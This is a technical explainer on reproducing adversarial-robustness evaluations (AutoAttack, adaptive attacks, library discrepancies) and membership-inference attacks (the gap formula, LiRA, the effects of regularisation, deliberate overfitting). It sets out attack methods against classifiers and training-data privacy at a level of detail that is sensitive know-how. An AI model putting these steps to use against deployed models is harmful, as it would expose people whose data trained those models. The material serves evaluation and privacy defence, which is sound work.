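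Croce and Hein tested over 50 models from recent papers. Of the 49 without a random component, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers claimed. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy 0.03 points above the published figure, which came from an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. They also ran nine tests on six models with random components, and robust accuracy was lower than claimed in every test.

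Four of the CIFAR-10 results show why a single attack isn't enough. The table includes models by Madry, Atzmon, Xiao, Pang and their respective colleagues. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give robust accuracy under the named attack.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Claimed robust accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
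| Atzmon | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On Pang's model, APGD with cross-entropy barely worked, but APGD with the DLR loss and five restarts cut accuracy to 0.49%. Square Attack did much better than cross-entropy APGD on three of the four models, which is a sign of masked gradients. It did worse on Madry's model, which was trained on attacked images and doesn't seem to have masked gradients. The 3-point drop in accuracy on Madry's model is typical of the sounder defences. Anyone who replaces a paper's PGD with AutoAttack can expect a drop of about that size even if the original work was careful.

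### Why some defences still need their own attack

No fixed settings suit every defence. An attacker designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, for example by including the defence's noise filter in the gradient calculation. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences, and nearly all of these defences had already been tested against adaptive attacks in their original papers. The team broke or substantially weakened all 13 using known techniques, but no single strategy worked on all of them, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

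Many of the original tests reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. Others used a loss function that didn't match the attacker's goal. More steps and restarts wouldn't have fixed that, because even a perfect search could have failed.

AutoAttack doesn't remove the need for adaptive attacks, because Croce and Hein presented it as a minimum test for new defences and didn't claim that it was the strongest possible attack. A defence that AutoAttack breaks has failed at that perturbation budget ε, but a model that withstands it may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for that model. To reproduce an adaptive attack, a researcher needs the original loss function and any approximations, as well as ε and the number of steps, and may have to redesign the attack for another architecture.

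### The same attack in different libraries

Most people run attacks from a library, and implementations with the same name can behave very differently. Ling and colleagues' DeepSec platform (2019) compared 16 attacks and 13 defences using newly written code. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019), Carlini checked four of the attacks and one of the defences and found at least one serious fault in each.

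DeepSec reported a 30.4% success rate for its version of the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. He also ran DeepSec's code 16 times and got an average of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. His 66% is almost five standard deviations above that average, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSec's PGD succeeded 82.4% of the time, while earlier work had reported 100%.

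DeepSec's comparison was also badly designed. It created its attack images using undefended models and then replayed them against the defended ones, so the attacks never searched for weaknesses in the defences. In one case, a simple attack succeeded on 39% of 134 images (about 52), while a stronger, repeated version succeeded on 16.3% of 1,000 (163). DeepSec also ranked defences by their average result across attacks, although a real attacker would choose the attack that works best.

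Carlini recommended checking new code against existing implementations such as those in CleverHans, a public library. This check is useful, but it can miss a fault that both implementations share. Pintor, Carlini and colleagues later found that PGD in CleverHans and three other libraries returned the last image instead of the best one.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, made a much larger comparison of 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They allowed each one 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. Their optimality score is 100% if an attack always finds a change as small as the best one found by any of the attacks, and 0% if it finds nothing useful. These are some of the scores for APGD:

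| Dataset and norm | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART library, 26% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Original code, 97.5% | ART library, 77.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib library, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib library, 97% | Original code, 39.1% |

Cinà and colleagues traced the ℓ1 gap between ART and the original code on CIFAR-10 to the default number of restarts, which was five in ART and one in the original. With five restarts, ART reached the limit on passes before it had tried smaller changes. Extra restarts normally make an attack stronger, so ART's version might do well with no limit on computation. Two people could run it with identical settings and still get different results if only one of them limits the number of passes.

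The ImageNet gap is harder to explain. The researchers noted that the original code used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. But the two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10, so the choice of loss can't matter equally on both datasets. Running the original code on ImageNet with the DLR loss would test whether the loss explains the gap. The original code is the right version for a re-run, even though it isn't always the best version of an attack.

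### Robustness evaluation in 2025 and 2026

The measurements above date from 2019 to 2024, and the maintainers of some libraries may have fixed the faults since then. But in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues wrote that public libraries still often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. They maintain a public ranking of implementations, which is a better guide than a fixed table from an old paper because they can update it as new attacks appear.

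AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it "the most reliable robustness evaluation to date", and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

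*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness tests as particularly sensitive to an attack's configuration and implementation. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews nine sources, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving" and gives two recent examples. TRADES, a well-established method for training robust models, can mask gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates. Defences that clean images with a diffusion model before classifying them have also looked stronger than they are, because the tests cleaned each image only once and calculated the gradients incorrectly.

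Adaptive attacks may no longer need a human expert. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they do, but that was before language models could work as programming agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences by themselves, and describes the task as hard but achievable. If agents become reliable at this, a person checking a defence could run many tailored attacks instead of one standard set.

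For now, someone reproducing an older evasion result should run both the paper's own attack, with its original settings, to check whether the published number is repeatable, and AutoAttack, to get a better estimate of the model's robustness. If the paper reported 47% robust accuracy, and its own attack gives 47% again but AutoAttack gives 44%, the reproduction has succeeded and the model is a little less robust than the paper claimed.

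## How overfitting of the target model changes membership leakage

The same membership inference attack, run with the same settings, can give very different results when one target model has memorised more of its training data than another. An early example was Shokri and colleagues' models trained on purchase data, with and without a strong penalty on large parameters. The generalisation gap explains part of the difference, but it can stay almost the same while the leakage changes several-fold.

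### What the gap guarantees

The simplest attack needs one query and no shadow models. The attacker calls a record a member if the target model classifies it correctly, and a non-member otherwise. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) showed how this attack's success depends on overfitting.

The attack flags every member that the model gets right, so its true-positive rate (TPR) equals the training accuracy. It also flags every non-member that the model gets right, so its false-positive rate (FPR) equals the test accuracy. On a balanced test, its accuracy is therefore

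(TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

or 50% plus half the generalisation gap. For Shokri and colleagues' shopping model, with its gap of 34 points, this gives 67%. Their own attack reached about 96%, so that model leaked far more than the gap alone would suggest. For their digit model the formula gives 52.8%, which is about the most their attack can have achieved.

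The formula is a useful check on a reproduction. If an attack with dozens of shadow models scores below the formula's value, either the code has a bug or the attack was designed for a different goal, such as identifying a few members with near certainty. The simple attack cannot do this, because it wrongly flags 92% of non-members when the model has 92% test accuracy.

Yeom and colleagues also proved a more general version. They define the attacker's advantage as TPR minus FPR, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Suppose the loss on a record can never exceed some bound B. The attacker looks up the loss, calls the record a non-member with probability loss/B, and otherwise calls it a member. The advantage is then

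(average test loss − average training loss) / B

If the average test loss is 0.4, the average training loss is 0.1 and the loss is bounded by 2, the attack's advantage is (0.4 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.15 and its balanced accuracy is 57.5%. The simple attack is the special case in which the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The theorem doesn't directly cover cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, because it has no upper bound.

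For models that predict a number, such as a price, overfitting can be measured as the ratio of the spread of errors on new records to the spread on training records. A ratio works better than a difference here because the size of the errors depends on the units. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the ratio is 2, the best attack based on the size of the error has an advantage of about 0.32, or 66% accuracy, whether the prices are in cents or dollars.

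### Leakage without overfitting

Overfitting is sufficient for leakage, since any gap gives the simple attack an advantage. But Yeom and colleagues proved that it isn't necessary, by designing a dishonest training algorithm. For each real record, the algorithm uses secret keys to generate the inputs and labels of a few artificial records, which it adds to the training set. An attacker who has the keys can work out the artificial inputs for any record and query the model on them. If the model returns all the expected labels, the record was almost certainly a member. With ten possible labels and three artificial records for each real one, a non-member would pass by chance once in 1,000 times.

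A developer who colludes with an attacker can train a model to reveal membership while keeping the gap between training and test performance small, because the model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs. In experiments, image classifiers trained this way revealed membership with very little loss of predictive accuracy. A small gap therefore can't guarantee privacy, but this result isn't evidence that honestly trained models leak in the same way.

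The gap is therefore a lower bound on the best attack's performance. An upper bound has to come from something else, such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training record can affect the trained model. For a guarantee with parameter k, where smaller values mean more privacy, the attacker's advantage is at most eᵏ − 1. At k = 0.1, no attack can exceed about 55% balanced accuracy. When k is above about 0.7, the bound is greater than 1 and no longer limits the attack.

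### How LiRA works

Stronger attacks use the model's confidence as well as its answer. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares the target model's confidence on a record with the confidence that would be normal for that record.

1. **Train shadow models with and without the record.** The attacker trains many models, each on a random half of a pool of data. For any given record, about half of the models have trained on it (the IN models) and half haven't (the OUT models), so one set of shadow models serves for every record in the pool.
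2. **Convert the confidences to log-odds.** For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability p that it gives to the record's correct label and computes log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 1, where 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost the same. Their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2.
3. **Fit two Gaussians.** The attacker calculates the mean and variance of the log-odds from the IN models, then does the same for the OUT models. Each pair of numbers defines a bell curve.
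4. **Compute the likelihood ratio.** The attacker queries the target model, converts its confidence to log-odds, and divides the height of the IN curve at that value by the height of the OUT curve.
5. **Apply a threshold.** If the ratio is high enough, the attacker calls the record a member.

In an invented example, the target model gives the correct label of each of two photographs a probability of 99.3%, which is a log-odds of 5.

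| Photograph | IN models: mean (standard deviation) | OUT models: mean (standard deviation) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 6 (1) | 2 (1.5) | 6.7 |
| Ordinary | 7 (1) | 6.5 (1) | 0.42 |

When a target model is equally confident about an unusual photograph and an ordinary one, that confidence can be evidence that the unusual photograph was in the training set and the ordinary one wasn't. An attack with a single loss threshold would give both the same label.

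Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with a loss threshold on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The first row below applies the gap formula to their models' gaps of about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and about 40 on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
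| Correct label means member | 54% | 70% | – | – |
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 82.6% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

LiRA's lead is only a few points of balanced accuracy, but it is much larger at a low FPR.

### Settings that change LiRA's result

A weaker result from LiRA doesn't necessarily mean that the target model leaks less, because the reimplementation may have left out part of the attack. Carlini and colleagues added the attack's components one at a time on CIFAR-10, which shows how much leaving something out can weaken the results.

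| Version of the attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all images | 0.0% |
| Separate threshold for each image | 1.7% |
| The same, with log-odds | 1.9% |
| The same, with Gaussians | 5.6% |
| The same, with queries on augmented copies | 8.4% |

The attack in the last row also queries the model on augmented copies, slightly altered versions of an image such as its mirror image. Developers often train on these as well as the original, so the model may have memorised them too. With one query per image, the TPR was 5.6%. Adding the mirror image raised it to 7.5%, and using 18 mirrored and shifted copies raised it to 8.4%. Using all 162 possible copies gave no further improvement.

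The main experiments used 256 shadow models, but the benefits diminished beyond 64. With fewer than 64, the attack got worse quickly because there were too few values to estimate a variance for each record. Keeping a separate mean for each record, but calculating one variance for all members and one for all non-members, let 16 shadow models perform nearly as well as the best attack. With 1,024 models, the shared variances did slightly worse than separate variances for each record, at 7.9% instead of 8.4%.

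An offline version of the attack needs less computation. It trains only OUT models and checks whether the target's confidence is unusually high for a non-member. The attacker can train these models once, before choosing which records to test. Its TPR at 0.1% FPR was at most 20% lower than that of the full attack with the same number of shadow models. On CIFAR-10, the best offline result was 7.1%.

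When a model is extremely confident, a computer may round p to exactly 1, and log(1 − p) then has no finite value. The researchers found it more stable to replace 1 − p with the sum of the probabilities of all the wrong labels. The scores they tried, including raw confidence and cross-entropy, all gave AUCs between 68% and 72%, but their TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude. Someone who checks a reimplementation only by its AUC could easily miss a numerically unstable or poorly chosen score.

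The attacker also has to guess how the developer trained the target model. Guessing the data augmentation correctly made more difference than guessing the architecture or the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters).

### What a different training recipe does

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) kept LiRA's main settings but changed how they trained the target models. They argued that earlier tests exaggerated the threat because the models they attacked were overconfident on their training data.

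The baseline followed the original LiRA recipe, which for images meant random flips and crops, Cutout (blanking out a square of each training image) and mild weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). The regularised recipe replaced Cutout with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. It also added rotation and colour changes, doubled the weight decay and used 10% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

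A third recipe added transfer learning. The researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and trained it briefly on the new data. They also increased dropout and weight decay.

For each recipe, 256 shadow models were trained, and each was used in turn as the target. The table gives the average results for the full version of LiRA. GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs, and Purchase-100 contains the shopping data. The loss ratio is the mean test loss divided by mean training loss.

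| Dataset and recipe | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 99.94% | 93.63% | 6.31 | 71.0 | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 98.78% | 94.09% | 4.69 | 1.88 | 2.72% |
| CIFAR-10, with transfer learning | 98.70% | 97.00% | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 96.75% | 69.30% | 27.45 | 10.16 | 15.79% |
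| CIFAR-100, regularised | 79.75% | 68.24% | 11.51 | 1.50 | 3.10% |
| CIFAR-100, with transfer learning | 92.71% | 83.56% | 9.15 | 1.84 | 2.37% |
| GTSRB, baseline | 99.30% | 98.69% | 0.61 | 1.37 | 0.27% |
| GTSRB, with transfer learning | 99.29% | 98.94% | 0.35 | 1.01 | 0.11% |
| Purchase-100, baseline | 99.70% | 94.91% | 4.79 | 1.70 | 4.49% |
| Purchase-100, regularised | 96.66% | 93.18% | 3.48 | 1.22 | 0.83% |

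On CIFAR-10, stronger regularisation reduced the gap between training and test accuracy by only about a quarter, from 6.31 to 4.69 points. The simple attack's accuracy would fall only from 53.2% to 52.3%, but LiRA's TPR fell by almost three-quarters.

Regularisation changed the mean losses in a way that the gap does not show. It raised the training loss from 0.0032 to 0.1351, but the test loss only from 0.2272 to 0.2535. In terms of the probability given to the correct label, this is a fall from 99.7% to 87% on training images and from 80% to 78% on test images. The regularised model still classifies nearly all its training images correctly, but with much less confidence, so its outputs on them are more like its outputs on new images.

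The change is clearer in log-odds, the scale LiRA uses. Converting the baseline model's mean losses gives about 5.7 for training images and 1.4 for test images, a gap of 4.3. For the regularised model, the values are 1.9 and 1.2, a gap of only 0.7. This calculation is rough because an average loss hides much of the variation between images, but it shows why the two Gaussians overlap so much more in the regularised model.

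### How large the reduction really is

The fall from 10.27% to 2.72% somewhat overstates the benefit of regularisation. Jebreel and colleagues also tested LiRA with a shared variance, which found 3.48% of members in the regularised CIFAR-10 model. The version with separate variances was stronger against the baseline model. An attacker would use whichever version works better against each model, so the reduction is about threefold instead of 3.8-fold. With transfer learning, the shared-variance attack found 0.83% of members instead of 0.52%, so the reduction is about 12-fold instead of 20-fold.

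All of these rates also depend on a threshold chosen using the target model's own scores, which favours the attacker.

The transfer-learning result also involved a change of architecture, from ResNet-18 for the CIFAR-10 baseline to EfficientNet-V2 for the pretrained model. But a pretrained ResNet-18 had a TPR of 0.78%, so the new architecture can't explain most of the drop. These tests covered only the images used in the final stage of training. Images from the original ImageNet training might still leak, and a developer who pretrains on private data would have to test for that separately.

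In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the components of the recipe on another network, WideResNet-28-2, again with CIFAR-10. They used the shared-variance attack throughout.

| Change to the recipe | Loss ratio | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 713.75 | 93.03% | 8.47% |
| Cutout added (original LiRA recipe) | 26.09 | 93.76% | 5.93% |
| Cutout and 25% dropout | 3.07 | 92.16% | 2.24% |
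| Cutout and 50% dropout | 1.75 | 89.97% | 1.01% |
| Cutout and ten times the weight decay | 2.10 | 92.21% | 1.39% |
| Cutout and 100 times the weight decay | 1.00 | 18.92% | 0.10% |
| Best combination | 1.42 | 93.18% | 1.21% |

The best combination included CutMix, rotation, colour changes, 10% dropout and twice the original weight decay. It reduced leakage almost fivefold and lowered test accuracy by 0.58 points. Heavy dropout reduced leakage slightly more but lowered accuracy by nearly four points, so combining several mild measures seems better than using one heavily.

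Jebreel and colleagues concluded that standard techniques can protect privacy "at no accuracy cost". That's true of their main CIFAR-10 results and of every transfer-learning result. Without transfer learning, however, regularisation lowered accuracy slightly, by about one point on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 points on Purchase-100.

Adding noise during training can also reduce leakage. Carlini and colleagues found that very small amounts of noise, together with a limit on each record's influence, reduced LiRA's performance to chance on CIFAR-10. The formal privacy guarantee at that noise level was too weak to be meaningful, so the protection in practice was much stronger than the guarantee. However, at their loosest limit on influence, the noise lowered the model's accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%.

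### The loss ratio as a warning sign

The loss ratio can be calculated without running an attack or training shadow models. Across 41 configurations, Jebreel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the logarithm of the loss ratio and LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, was 0.78.

A correlation of 0.77 accounts for about 59% of the variation in TPR, so many exceptions are possible. The study used only four datasets, so the 41 configurations aren't independent tests. In the results above, the CIFAR-100 baseline has a much lower loss ratio than the CIFAR-10 baseline but leaks more. On CIFAR-100, adding transfer learning to the regularised recipe raised the ratio from 1.50 to 1.84 but lowered the TPR.

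A model with a ratio below 2 can still leak membership. The Purchase-100 baseline has a ratio of 1.70, yet LiRA found 4.49% of its members at an FPR of 0.1%, which is 45 times the rate for guessing. A very low ratio may also mean that the model has learned almost nothing, as happened with the highest weight decay, so the researchers recommend reading the ratio alongside the test loss and accuracy.

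Very high ratios are hard to compare because the training loss is close to zero. The ratio of 713.75 comes from a training loss of 0.0004, and because of rounding alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 630 to 820. Adding Cutout reduced the ratio by a factor of 27 but the TPR by only 30%. The ratio is most useful for spotting a large difference between two target models trained on the same data.

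### Models with the same gap and different leakage

Carlini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models of various sizes with different optimisers and augmentations. Models with larger gaps between train and test accuracy generally leaked more, but LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR differed a hundredfold between some models with identical gaps. More accurate models also tended to leak more, which seems to contradict the idea that good generalisation protects privacy.

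Long and colleagues reported in 2018 that even well-generalised models expose some records. They later published an attack that makes confident guesses only about outliers, records unlike any others in the data. Carlini and colleagues ran their own version of it on the 10% of images furthest from their nearest neighbour. On CIFAR-10, its balanced accuracy was 53.5%, slightly less than the gap formula gives for calling every correctly classified image a member. But its TPR at 0.1% FPR was 2.2%, while the loss threshold identified no members at that FPR.

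The gap between training and test accuracy is an average over all records, so a few that are easy to identify as members barely affect it. Suppose a model has 10,000 members, and LiRA can identify 100 unusual ones with certainty. LiRA's true positive rate is then at least 1%, with almost no false positives. If the model would have misclassified all 100 without training on them, they add one percentage point to the gap. If it would have classified them correctly but with low confidence, they add nothing. Another model could have the same one-point gap because training made it slightly more accurate on thousands of ordinary records, none of which an attacker could confidently identify as members.

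An experiment by Carlini and colleagues supports this explanation. They added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set and measured how far apart the IN and OUT Gaussians were for each one. Correctly labelled images from another collection were somewhat easier to detect than normal CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10 test images with random labels were much easier, probably because a model is unlikely to predict the wrong label for an image it hasn't memorised.

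The finding about accuracy is harder to reconcile with the 2026 results, in which regularised models leaked less at similar or better accuracy. One likely explanation is that the two studies varied different things. Carlini and colleagues compared networks of different sizes and found that the larger ones leaked more in both families they tested. Larger networks are often more accurate and can memorise more. Jebreel and colleagues strengthened the regularisation on the same network, so they could reduce memorisation without shrinking the model.

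The 2021 results also agree with the 2026 ones on this point, because Carlini and colleagues found that stronger augmentation made a network of fixed size harder to attack. A proper test would vary network size and regularisation independently. If the explanation is right, leakage should rise with size under every training recipe and fall with stronger regularisation at every size.

Carlini and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a model may have to memorise some examples to reach the best possible accuracy. This would make sense for rare cases, such as the only photograph of an unusual kind of aircraft. Even good regularisation left some training examples exposed, as the attack on the regularised CIFAR-10 model still had a TPR of 2.72%, or 27 times the rate for guessing.

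The two teams also disagree about which models are realistic. Jebreel and colleagues think the original recipe produces unusually overconfident models. Carlini and colleagues described their models as well generalised, and they also attacked public CIFAR-10 models trained by an outside developer. On one of these, a ResNet-34, LiRA identified about 5% of members at 0.1% FPR. This is good evidence that a developer can produce a leaky model unintentionally, although a public demonstration model may not resemble one a hospital would use.

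### Checking the target before the attack

The 2026 baselines partly reproduce the 2021 experiments but get different results. On CIFAR-100, the TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 27.6% to 15.79%. Weaker overfitting probably explains much of the fall, since the gap between training and test accuracy was about 27 points in the new models instead of 40. On CIFAR-10, the TPR rose from 8.4% to 10.27% even though the gap shrank from about 8 points to 6.31.

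The choice of network may partly explain the CIFAR-10 result. With the original training recipe and the shared-variance attack, Jebreel and colleagues found a TPR of 9.14% on ResNet-18 but 5.93% on WideResNet-28-2.

Anyone reproducing a membership inference attack should therefore compare the target models' training loss as well as their test accuracy before looking for bugs in the attack. For example, a reproduction might get a TPR of 2.7% on CIFAR-10 instead of the expected 10.3%, even though the target model's test accuracy is 94%, as in the original. If the model's training loss is 0.135 instead of 0.003, the model is a more likely cause than a bug in the attack code.

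## Overfitting a model on purpose to reach a published leakage level

Suppose a paper reports that its membership inference attack has 70% accuracy, and a careful reproduction gets 55%. The new target model may have memorised less of its training data. The person reproducing the attack can easily close the gap by training the model for longer, or on fewer records, until the attack reaches 70%. The result then looks like a successful reproduction, but that person chose it in advance.

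It isn't clear how often people overfit a model to match a published leakage level. In the best-documented cases, they overfit the model so that an attack has something to find, without aiming for a particular leakage level.

### Documented cases

The clearest example is *Salem paper attacks*, an online course notebook that recreates three attacks by Salem and colleagues. It uses 1,000 artificial records with 300 features each, because having few records and many features would "force the target model to overfit". The target was a network with about 63,000 parameters, trained on 250 records with no penalty on large parameter values. A code comment about the network reads "making it big to make it overfit".

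The model classified all its training records correctly but only 44.8% of new ones, which is no better than guessing between two classes. The author commented, "SUCCESS. The model overfits a lot." An attack with one shadow model then reached 86.8% accuracy. Overfitting on purpose is reasonable in a lesson, because the author is open about it and the aim is to show students how the attack works.

Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos claim more broadly that researchers "intentionally train their models for a large fixed number of epochs" (passes over the training data) until a large gap appears between training and test accuracy. They may be right, but a long training run doesn't prove that the researchers meant to overfit.

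In *ML-DOCTOR*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested attacks on 20 image classifiers that they had trained for 300 epochs each. All 20 had 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 91.6%. The researchers used weight decay, so they probably weren't trying to overfit.

The way the original experiment split its data may have contributed to the published leakage level. Each dataset was divided into four equal parts so that the attacker's shadow models had separate data, which left only a quarter of the images for training the target model. For STL10, a set of 13,000 photographs, that's about 3,250 images. Someone who repeats the attack on a model trained with all the images could get a weaker result even if every other setting is the same.

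Attack libraries can let the user choose the target model. The attacks in *Amulet* (2025), a Python library, accept PyTorch models, so the amount of overfitting depends on whoever trains the model.

### Working backwards from the published figure

Before changing the training, it's worth checking whether overfitting could explain the published result. The simple attack labels every correctly classified record a member. Its accuracy is 50% plus half the generalisation gap, so reaching 70% requires a gap of 40 percentage points.

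If a model has 90% test accuracy, the gap between its training and test accuracy is at most 10 points, because training accuracy can't exceed 100%. The attack therefore can't do better than 55%. For the attack to reach 70%, the model's test accuracy would have to be 60% or lower.

| Published accuracy of the simple attack | Gap needed | Highest possible test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 points | 90% |
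| 60% | 20 points | 80% |
| 70% | 40 points | 60% |
| 80% | 60 points | 40% |
| 90% | 80 points | 20% |

If a paper reports 70% for this attack on a model with 90% test accuracy, something other than overfitting must be responsible, and a likely cause is the mix of members and non-members in the test. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu attacked a CIFAR-100 model with 99.98% training accuracy and 82.83% test accuracy. The attack was 87.74% accurate on a test with five members for every non-member, but its balanced accuracy was only 66.65%. Someone who got 66.65% and was aiming for 87.74% might overfit the model to make up the 21 points, when the only difference was the proportion of members in the test.

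Attacks that use the model's confidence can exceed the limits in the table. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* includes a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with a gap of 37.64 points. The simple attack would score 68.8% on this model, but an attack based on modified entropy, which is low when the model is confident in the correct label, scored 81.97%.

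### Training for longer

The same ResNet-18 shows how the gap develops during training. The loss ratios below are calculated from the published losses.

| Epoch | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Training loss | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.63% | 37.62% | 5.01 | 2.1265 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 67.82% | 48.14% | 19.68 | 1.0763 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 71.39% | 48.74% | 22.65 | 0.9672 | 2.3 |
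| 110 | 99.02% | 61.64% | 37.38 | 0.0538 | 32 |
| 120 | 99.62% | 61.98% | 37.64 | 0.0255 | 69 |
| 200 | 99.98% | 62.34% | 37.64 | 0.0054 | 312 |

Attacks on the model generally improved as training continued. Much of the growth in the gap came between epochs 100 and 110, probably because the learning rate fell then. Two people who stop training ten epochs apart could therefore get very different target models.

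The gap was 37.64 points at both epoch 120 and epoch 200, but the training loss fell by almost 80% in between. A model trained until its gap matched the published one could still be much less confident on its training data than the published model.

Liu and colleagues found that membership inference on two sets of face photographs improved as training went from 10 to 100 epochs, then levelled off. By then, their learning rate had dropped to 1% of its starting value, so further training probably changed the models very little. The number of epochs is therefore hard to interpret without the learning-rate schedule.

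Rezaei and Liu also tracked their attacks during training. On CIFAR-10, the test loss of an AlexNet model stopped improving around epoch 80. Before that, the attacks were barely better than guessing. Afterwards, they improved much more on images the model misclassified than on those it classified correctly.

That improvement is less worrying than it sounds. In most of the experiments, the models misclassified only a handful of training images after epoch 160, so an attacker could do very well on misclassified images by calling all of them non-members. This raises the attack's accuracy without identifying anyone whose data was in the training set.

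### Other ways to increase overfitting

Training the target model on fewer records can increase leakage. The 2016 paper that introduced shadow models measured this effect on CIFAR-10. The attack's median precision was 78% when the target model had 2,500 training images and 71% when it had 15,000. Since the attack found almost all the members, these figures correspond to balanced accuracies of roughly 86% and 80%. The model trained on 15,000 images was still heavily overfitted, with a test accuracy of 60%, which may be why six times as much data lowered the attack's precision only modestly.

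**No augmentation or weight decay.** Removing Cutout increased leakage in Jebreel and colleagues' experiment, but removing regularisation doesn't always cause overfitting. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, switching off one regularisation method at a time. In each case they list 90.78% training accuracy and 90.34% test accuracy, so the model barely overfitted and regularisation had little to prevent. Their attacks scored between 50% and 54%.

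That experiment is hard to repeat exactly because it's unclear which optimiser they used. They wrote that they used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but the two accuracies are identical to the ones they list for another optimiser, Adam, and different from the ones they list for SGD.

A larger model does not always leak more. On CIFAR-100, the modified-entropy attack scored 65.22% against a four-layer network, 81.97% against ResNet-18 and 82.29% against the much larger ResNet-50. ResNet-18 already classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so a larger network had little left to memorise. Liu and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's complexity and an attack's success, but even their smallest network, which also had four layers, reached 100% training accuracy. Carlini and colleagues found more leakage from larger networks, so the effect of size probably depends on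 the training recipe and the attack.

**Wrong labels.** A model can only fit a randomly mislabelled image by memorising it. *A Full-Pipeline Framework* reports results for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with different shares of the training labels replaced at random.

| Wrong labels | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.34% | 37.64 |
| 1% | 61.88% | 38.10 |
| 5% | 54.52% | 45.46 |
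| 10% | 49.46% | 50.50 |
| 20% | 38.08% | 61.90 |
| 50% | 13.96% | 85.99 |

Training accuracy was at least 99.95% in every case. With 10% wrong labels, the modified-entropy attack's balanced accuracy rose from 81.97% to 87.49%, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR rose only from 8.92% to 9.18%. For RMIA, which uses shadow models and likelihood ratios, the TPR fell from 9.44% to 7.22%.

The attack had mostly become better at recognising non-members. It could rule out 72.48% of them, up from 60.71%, while missing only 0.1% of members. A reproducer could use wrong labels to match a published attack accuracy and still have a model on which the attack confidently identifies hardly any more members.

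### Using an overfitted model to test the code

An overfitted model is useful as a positive control, which is a test that should succeed if the equipment works. The simple attack would score 77.6% on the course notebook's model, so a more sophisticated attack should do at least that well. If the sophisticated attack scores 50%, there is almost certainly a bug. For example, the notebook turns off shuffling at one step so that the membership labels stay in the same order as the records. If the labels were in a random order, the attack's results would look like random guessing.

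But a control can be too easy to attack. In the notebook, an attack whose shadow model was trained on data from a different distribution also scored 86.8%. The target was so overfitted that the attacker's choice of data made almost no difference. The control would therefore be unlikely to reveal that someone had loaded the wrong shadow dataset, and a mildly overfitted model would be a more sensitive test.

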